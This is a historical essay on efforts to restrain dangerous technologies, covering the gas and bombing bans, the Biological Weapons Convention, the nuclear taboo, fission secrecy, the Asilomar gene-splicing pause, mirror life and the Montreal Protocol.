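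The economist Thomas Schelling asked how enemies who can't negotiate settle on a limit. Each side has to guess what the other will accept, so the limit must be one that both would think of independently. "No gas" meets this condition. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might be just as humane, but each side would have to guess the details, and one wrong guess could end the restraint.

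Schelling's argument explains where the line was but not why both sides wanted one. The pattern of gas use in Ethiopia, China and Iran suggests that fear of retaliation was the strongest motive. Military distaste made restraint easier, since generals who expected little from gas lost little by not using it. The effect of the taboo is harder to detect. One president's refusal to use gas at Iwo Jima is probably the best evidence for it, but a single case is weak support for a general theory.

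### The bombing of cities

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, and most of the great powers declined to renew the ban in 1907. German airships were bombing cities by 1914. In 1923 a commission of lawyers, again at The Hague, drafted rules for air warfare that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. The rules allowed aircraft to attack only military objectives, including arms factories and the railways that armies used. Near the front, aircraft could also bomb a town if it probably held enough troops to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules. At a disarmament conference in the early 1930s, Britain proposed banning bombing except for policing remote parts of its empire.

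On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt asked the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their opponents did the same. Germany was already bombing Poland. Later that month its aircraft devastated Warsaw, which Germany said was a defended city and therefore a lawful target.

The restraint between Britain and Germany lasted about eight months. On 14 May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 850 people. The next day the British government allowed its bombers to attack oil plants and railways in western Germany. On the night of 24 August German crews looking for industrial targets bombed central London, apparently by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night, and in September Germany began the mass raids on London. RAND, which studied the episode for its bearing on future wars, describes a gradual slide into indiscriminate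 bombing.

Scharre thinks restraint failed mainly because the rule was less clear than "no gas". Soldiers who find gas in their trench know that the enemy has broken the ban. Whether a bombing broke the rule depended on what the crew had meant to hit, which the people underneath couldn't tell. A bomb on a house could be a navigator's error, a near miss on a factory or the start of a campaign against civilians.

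Bomber crews often did not know what they had hit. In August 1941 a British study of aerial photographs found that only one in three aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. At that accuracy, no air force could keep a promise to bomb only military objectives at night. In February 1942 the British government told its bomber force to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain and at least 350,000 people in Germany during the war. A single American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people.

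Reciprocity, which had helped prevent the use of gas, probably made the bombing worse, because each side treated ambiguous raids as provocations and retaliated. Bombing also looked more useful than gas. After the fall of France in June 1940, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany, and it might have abandoned even a clearer rule on bombing. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions banned treating a whole town as a single target, though the United States has never ratified it.

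### Germ weapons

Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed germ weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought germs acted too slowly and unpredictably to be of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

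Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making and keeping germ weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government helped write the convention and then violated it. From about 1973 it ran much of its germ weapons programme through Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation for making medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected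 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief but would have been hard to design, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol until the United States rejected it in 2001.

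In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group that put verification back on their agenda. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists seven subjects on which the group must report before a review conference in 2027, including verification, scientific change and help for countries that are attacked. Delegates made only modest progress at a session in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report.

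Verification is further off than that percentage suggests. In August delegates were settling what future discussions of verification might cover and had not agreed to any inspections. NTI adds that they were still divided over trade in biological materials. Some states want easier access for peaceful research, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon.

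The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention had no way to verify compliance and warned that AI and biotechnology were making germ weapons easier to obtain. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, had said in August that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. Some delegates were already considering whether to move the work to another forum. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as an option, which could cover investigations of alleged use.

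The convention may have done some good even without inspectors. An earlier report by CBW Events (2026) notes that germ weapons spread less widely in the past half-century than many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The doubts that persuaded Nixon could also have deterred other governments.

The four dates used to compare technologies come out in an unusual order for these weapons.

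| Weapon | Capability first usable | First credible warning | First binding rule | First evidence that a rule worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1899 | 1900, when the Hague declaration took effect | 1939–1945, between the European powers |
| Bombing of cities | 1914 | 1899 | 1900, for five years only | None by 1945 |
| Germ weapons | About 1940, when Japan attacked Chinese cities | 1925 | 1928, when the Geneva Protocol took effect | Uncertain, because nobody inspects |

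In each case, governments foresaw the danger and agreed on a rule before the weapon was in serious use, but they did not keep to the rule once the weapon seemed useful.

### The nuclear taboo and its tests

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo also restrains the use of nuclear weapons. She describes "a widespread revulsion toward nuclear weapons and broadly held inhibitions on their use" (quoted by Allison and colleagues). Her main evidence is that American leaders did not use them even against enemies who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam, or Iraq in 1991. Leaders may also have had practical reasons, such as a lack of suitable targets or fear of losing allies. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, argues that strategists pay too little attention to fears of this kind, which do not depend on an enemy's threats.

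Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), tested whether the American public had absorbed such a taboo. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample a made-up news story closely modeled on President Truman's choice in 1945. In the story, as described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and gets stuck. The president can either march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 more Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

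Each group of participants read about a different air strike. When the strike used conventional bombs and killed 100,000 civilians, 67% preferred it to the march on Tehran. The share was 55.6% when a nuclear weapon killed the same number, and 47.7% when it killed 2 million. In each nuclear group, about 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Newspapers tended to repeat the 59% figure, which includes people who would have chosen the march.

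In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader remain as a spiritual figure without political power. Truman had made a similar concession over the Japanese emperor. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that 41.1% took the deal, while 40.3% still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. Saving soldiers can't have been the only motive for many of those who preferred the nuclear strike. Support for nuclear use was also higher among people who favoured the death penalty, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

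Charli Carpenter, who repeated the Iran experiment with Alexander Montgomery, thinks results like these exaggerate public support for killing civilians. She argues in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) that in a real crisis human rights groups and generals would remind the public of the Geneva Conventions, reminders that a short news story leaves out. Sagan and Valentino think the experiment understates public support, because no story can reproduce the anger and urgency of 1945.

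They later tested competing arguments. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, summarises the results. Legal and moral arguments had little effect. Support did fall when people were warned that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, and this effect lasted after they had heard the other side.

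Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), found in a four-country experiment that Israelis were the most willing to use them and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between. National Affairs' *Trigger Warning* presents an experiment in mainland China and argues that earlier studies overestimated public resistance there, because people who would rather not use nuclear weapons may still approve if their government uses them.

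In autumn 2024 researchers ran the Iran scenario again with 2,957 Americans and varied how many American soldiers were expected to die in the ground war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths, and 50% did when the figure was 40,000. Between the same two conditions, support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. These figures are lower than those from 2015, but the samples and the wording differed, so they don't show that the taboo has grown stronger.

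The list of options also changed people's choices. When participants had to choose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people, 27.6% chose the strike. When the researchers added the option of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000, the share choosing either strike rose to 40%. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". This fits Schelling's point about simple lines, since people who had refused a nuclear strike accepted one when they could compare it with something worse.

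Allison and colleagues found a much stronger aversion with a different design. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian arms factory, randomly varying the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. Switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowered approval by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" of people lowered it by 0.57. Participants rated biological and chemical weapons only slightly higher than nuclear ones. When a nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one had 65%, participants chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

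Fear of retaliation did not account for these preferences, because participants thought a Chinese counterattack about equally likely after a chemical strike (87.6%) and a conventional one (87.1%). But participants could always destroy the factory another way, and no American soldiers' lives depended on the choice. Together, the experiments suggest that many people dislike nuclear weapons as such, but that a good number of them would set that dislike aside to save their own country's troops, which makes it weaker than a taboo in the strict sense.

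None of these studies tested presidents or generals, whose decisions are the basis of Tannenwald's argument. They do suggest that the public might not object if a president wanted to use a nuclear weapon.

### Scharre's conditions

Scharre compared bans from several centuries to see why some had held. He found that a ban works best when the weapon seems horrible but not very useful, the rule is simple, few countries need to cooperate, and each can see whether the others comply. Complete bans have a better record than rules about how to use a weapon. A treaty matters mainly because it makes the rule clear to everyone, but countries follow the rule because of reciprocity. For weapons that are still developing, he recommends rules based on a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, which soon go out of date.

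The history of gas fits most of these conditions. The 1899 declaration described a particular kind of projectile, and Germany released gas from cylinders instead. The 1925 Protocol covered every method, and it held between armies that could retaliate and did not expect much from gas. It banned only use, which shows that a rule can be simple and effective without abolishing the weapon. The draft rules on bombing met almost none of the conditions. They depended on intentions and exceptions, and they restricted something air forces badly wanted to do.

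Germ weapons are a harder case. The 1972 convention is short and its ban is complete, and it covers a weapon that most people find horrible and many soldiers consider useless. But it gives members no way to see what the others are doing, and secrecy allowed the Soviet Union to run a germ weapons programme despite the ban on possession. The Soviet Union is not known to have used these weapons in war, which would have been more visible and would have risked a nuclear reply.

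Scharre derived his conditions partly from the cases of gas and bombing, so their fit with those cases is not independent evidence for them. Later events are a fairer test. In 2018 he counted the ban on anti-personnel landmines among the successes, since it forbids possession. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided they might need landmines and left the treaty. Scharre had also written that military usefulness is decisive, and he was right about that.

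## Scientists who hold back or settle the facts: gene splicing and the ozone layer

Governments that agreed to ban gas or the bombing of cities already knew roughly what those weapons could do. With some later technologies, scientists saw the danger first, and for a while only they could decide whether to publish what they knew or continue the work. Scientists have also settled factual disputes between governments.

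### Keeping fission secret, 1939–1940

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, newly arrived in England as a refugee, realised that if a nucleus released two neutrons when struck by one, it might start an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy in science.

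In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. A chain reaction was possible only if the splitting nuclei also released neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, now in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed to stop. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

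In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he let a majority of his colleagues overrule him and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers.

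Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributes this to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found other reasons. The French scientists believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and feared that losing credit for discoveries would cost them funding for nuclear power research. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They also thought the secret was out, because an American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the crucial discovery.

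On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Szilard had more success the next year. In spring 1940 Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to build a reactor. A senior Columbia physicist persuaded a reluctant Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war. Some historians are less sure, because German officials may have known that purer graphite would work and rejected it as too expensive.

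In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled American publication on the subject, without government involvement. Breit could use the Academy's name, and he promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Germany's invasion of France also made scientists more willing to agree. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

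### A pause in gene splicing

In gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies it. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg made one of the first of these combined DNA molecules in the early 1970s, using DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. He planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but decided not to after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. By the end of 1973 other researchers had made the technique simple enough for many laboratories to use.

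In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to write guidelines. No one is known to have broken the pause.

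About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead with safeguards that "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They described four levels of containment.

| Level | Intended experiments | Main precautions |
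|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well-understood hazards, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | Work that could well produce a harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, and host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
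| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and host organisms shown by testing to grow only in the laboratory |

The weakened hosts were a second safeguard in case someone made a mistake. In 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory and could not survive the bile in the human gut. The NIH would approve such a strain only if no more than about one cell in 100 million survived in natural conditions.

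The scientists at Asilomar thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues admitted that their estimates of risk were partly guesswork, so they wanted protection to be strictest at the start, with regular reviews and research on how well laboratory bacteria survived outside.

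The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. It could cut off grants to scientists who ignored them, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. Specialists in infectious disease later concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. In experiments on mice, bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary good practice.

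Gene splicing has only the first three of the four dates used to compare technologies: 1973, 1974 and 1976. The fourth is missing because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the rules worked.

### Criticism of Asilomar

The most common complaint is about who was invited. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the attendees as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Most of the scientists were molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique. Few people spoke for the laboratories' neighbours or the technicians who would handle the bacteria. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that molecular biologists did not normally study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from other specialists.

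The organisers also kept germ weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was beginning to use gene splicing in its secret weapons programme. Nobody yet had much money at stake, which probably made the meeting easier. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, was not founded until 1976.

Berg replied in later articles that the organisers left out the wider questions because they had so little time, and that letting journalists in helped win public trust. Other scientists thought the rules were too strict. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon came to think the precautions were unnecessary.

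Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly support both sides. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments planned at Harvard and appointed a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field. After months of hearings, the panel let the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The residents were able to judge the evidence, as the critics had argued the public could, but they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

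The rules were stricter than most of the work needed, but an agency could loosen them within two years. Congress took far longer to amend its ban on cancer-causing food additives. Everyone at Asilomar had a reason to prevent a laboratory accident, so the meeting is weaker evidence about dangers that people might create on purpose or profit from creating.

### Modified flu viruses and mirror life

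In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work.

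The pause lasted a year. Unlike the scientists of 1974, these researchers had already done the experiments that alarmed people. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that knowing the dangerous mutations would help people watch for them in wild viruses. Critics replied that such warnings had little practical use and that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

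In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review process, which examined only a handful of projects in its first few years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous research of this kind and called for a new policy. Researchers and officials still disagree about which experiments are too dangerous, which has made it hard to decide when a pause should end.

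The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules of life exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left hand without a right. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and might eventually build a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape both the viruses that normally kill bacteria and immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. It could then infect people, animals and plants. They thought building one was at least ten years away and recommended that nobody try. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

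Scientists discussed the warning at several conferences in 2025, including one for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and a committee that advises UNESCO on bioethics recommended a moratorium. The scientists disagreed about how much of the preliminary research should also stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. As with gene splicing in 1974, few people yet stand to profit from mirror life. Scientists have had time to object before anyone can create it, though they have less evidence that the danger is real.

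### The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people. Industry later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

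Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy perhaps 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The damage had probably begun before anyone suspected it. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* finds in simulations that the loss in the upper stratosphere between 1950 and 1964 was about eleven times larger than natural variation would explain.

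The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries restricted them. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on production.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted a loss that large or that sudden. Chemists soon proposed that chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of icy clouds over Antarctica, producing forms that destroy ozone.

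The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. Scientists had not yet proved what caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through it that month, and their results, released two weeks after the signing, showed ozone disappearing where chlorine monoxide was plentiful. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had deliberately left the Antarctic findings out of the talks because the cause was still in dispute. They relied instead on the broader theory that CFCs deplete ozone, which more than ten years of laboratory and atmospheric measurements supported. The hole probably still influenced the talks through public pressure.

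### Why governments agreed and kept to it

The economics made the Montreal Protocol easier for the United States to support. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided over many decades. The agency estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Few nuclear weapons agreements offered a country so much regardless of what its rivals did.

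Only a few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. Substitutes for many uses were not yet on sale. DuPont had studied some in the 1970s but stopped when regulation seemed unlikely, because they would cost more than CFCs and few customers would buy them voluntarily. The Protocol created a market for substitutes, so it's misleading to say that governments acted only because substitutes already existed. But the companies knew they could probably make them, which made limits much easier to accept.

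Without trade rules, a country could have stayed out of the Protocol and sold cheap CFCs to everyone else. Members therefore agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them as well. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 they also had a fund to pay for new equipment. Every country eventually joined.

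The original cuts would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer, but the Protocol required members to review its limits at least every four years in light of new evidence. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), scientific assessments on that schedule directly inform decisions under the Protocol. Members can tighten the limits on a substance already covered without each ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end most CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

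### Emissions and recovery

The UN's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the most common of these substances, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to around 45,000 in 2020. Most of the remaining emissions were leaks from old foam and equipment. For CFCs, the four dates are about 1930, 1974, 1978 and the mid-1990s, when total chlorine from these gases in the lower atmosphere began to fall.

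The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which enlarged the area cold enough for ozone loss. NOAA estimates that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

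The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that these dates assume current policies continue. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

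The Protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, may delay recovery. Negotiators allowed it because they expected feedstock use to decline and only about 0.5% to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that leaks at this rate would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Susan Solomon, who worked on the study and helped explain the ozone hole in the 1980s, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery*.

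Down To Earth puts the delayed recovery at about 2073, which seems to conflict with the 2040 date for most of the world. The later date probably refers to the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, while 2040 refers to ozone itself, which other changes in the atmosphere also affect. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the expected return of these chemicals to their pre-1980 level moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 one. Some of the change came from real emissions and some from better estimates of how long the gases last.

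Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air, much as governments do to detect nuclear tests. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should, although countries had declared almost no production since 2010. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the extra gas to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

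This kind of detection depends on enough stations in the right places. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the Protocol's members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 for the fund that helps developing countries, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. But they could not agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also did not resolve the gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the larger amounts scientists observe in the air.

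### Pugwash and arms control

In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas credited part of the Montreal agreement to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in the same issue.

Adler argued that American scientists and strategists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT, developed a new theory of arms control in the late 1950s. They thought complete disarmament was unrealistic, and that each side would be safer if neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. So they reached the surprising conclusion that missile defences were dangerous. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and the American government gradually adopted their ideas.

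In Adler's account, the ideas reached Moscow largely through the Pugwash conferences. These began in July 1957, when 22 scientists, including Szilard, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in response to an appeal by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. Scientists from both sides could talk there without committing their governments. American participants argued against missile defence at several meetings in the 1960s. Their Soviet colleagues at first found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon, and so did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when American officials raised the subject in 1967. The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

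The order of events fits Adler's claim, but the Soviet government had other reasons to sign. Its missile defences around Moscow worked poorly, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system that might have worked better. Soviet military planners kept preparing to fight a nuclear war, so the government may have accepted the limits without accepting the theory. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash, and some of what they said there was probably government policy.

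Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on interviews and Soviet documents, gives the scientists more credit. He found that some of them passed on arguments they had heard from Americans to senior Soviet officials. Their influence depended heavily on whether the Soviet leader would listen, because the system gave outsiders few other ways to affect policy.

The test-ban talks show both the use and the limits of the channel. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic seismometers that could record underground explosions without foreign inspectors present. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, but the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The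 instruments were much like those proposed in 1962, but Gorbachev was now willing to let Americans operate them there.

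## Good advice that institutions did not use

The 1962 proposal for sealed seismometers lacked uptake for 24 years, meaning that decision-makers did not use it. If good advice often goes unused, better forecasts alone will do little to close the gap. Three well-known warnings about war, from 1898, 1944 and 1945, show what can happen to a forecast after someone makes it.

### Bloch's war of entrenchments

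Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and a leading figure in the Russian Empire's railways, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He argued that modern rifles had made attacking almost hopeless. They could hit a man two miles away, gave off no smoke to show where the shooter lay, and fired half a dozen bullets without reloading. Bloch predicted that attackers would die in the last few hundred yards, so both sides would dig in. He wrote in *Is War Now Impossible?*, an English abridgement of 1899, that "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle." He expected a continuous line of trenches with no flank to go round, and a war that would end only when one side was exhausted.

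The Western Front of 1914 to 1918 looked much as Bloch had predicted. But he also thought, wrongly, that governments would not start a war that was bound to ruin them. He also did not foresee heavy guns firing at targets out of sight, which gave artillery officers a reason to discount him.

History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* describes how British officers received the theory in June 1901, when a military institute in London had his paper read aloud. The paper was so long that the discussion took two more meetings. An artillery colonel said that guns could keep the defenders' heads down while the infantry advanced. A cavalryman insisted that his branch had a great future, and a general complained of "namby-pamby so-called humanitarianism". The best objection came from Admiral Fremantle, who said that heavy losses had never stopped governments from going to war.

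Events before 1914 did not settle the argument. In the war of 1904–1905, Japanese infantry repeatedly took Russian positions by frontal attack, with terrible casualties. A British artillery captain concluded that the offensive worked, while the military writer Basil Liddell Hart later cited the war as proof that Bloch had been right. The British army took the danger seriously enough that its regulations warned against frontal attacks on prepared positions and told commanders to go round the side. But by the end of 1914 the trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, leaving no side to go round. Bloch also lacked allies because, Sapper writes, he was too much of a pacifist for soldiers and knew too much about weapons for pacifists.

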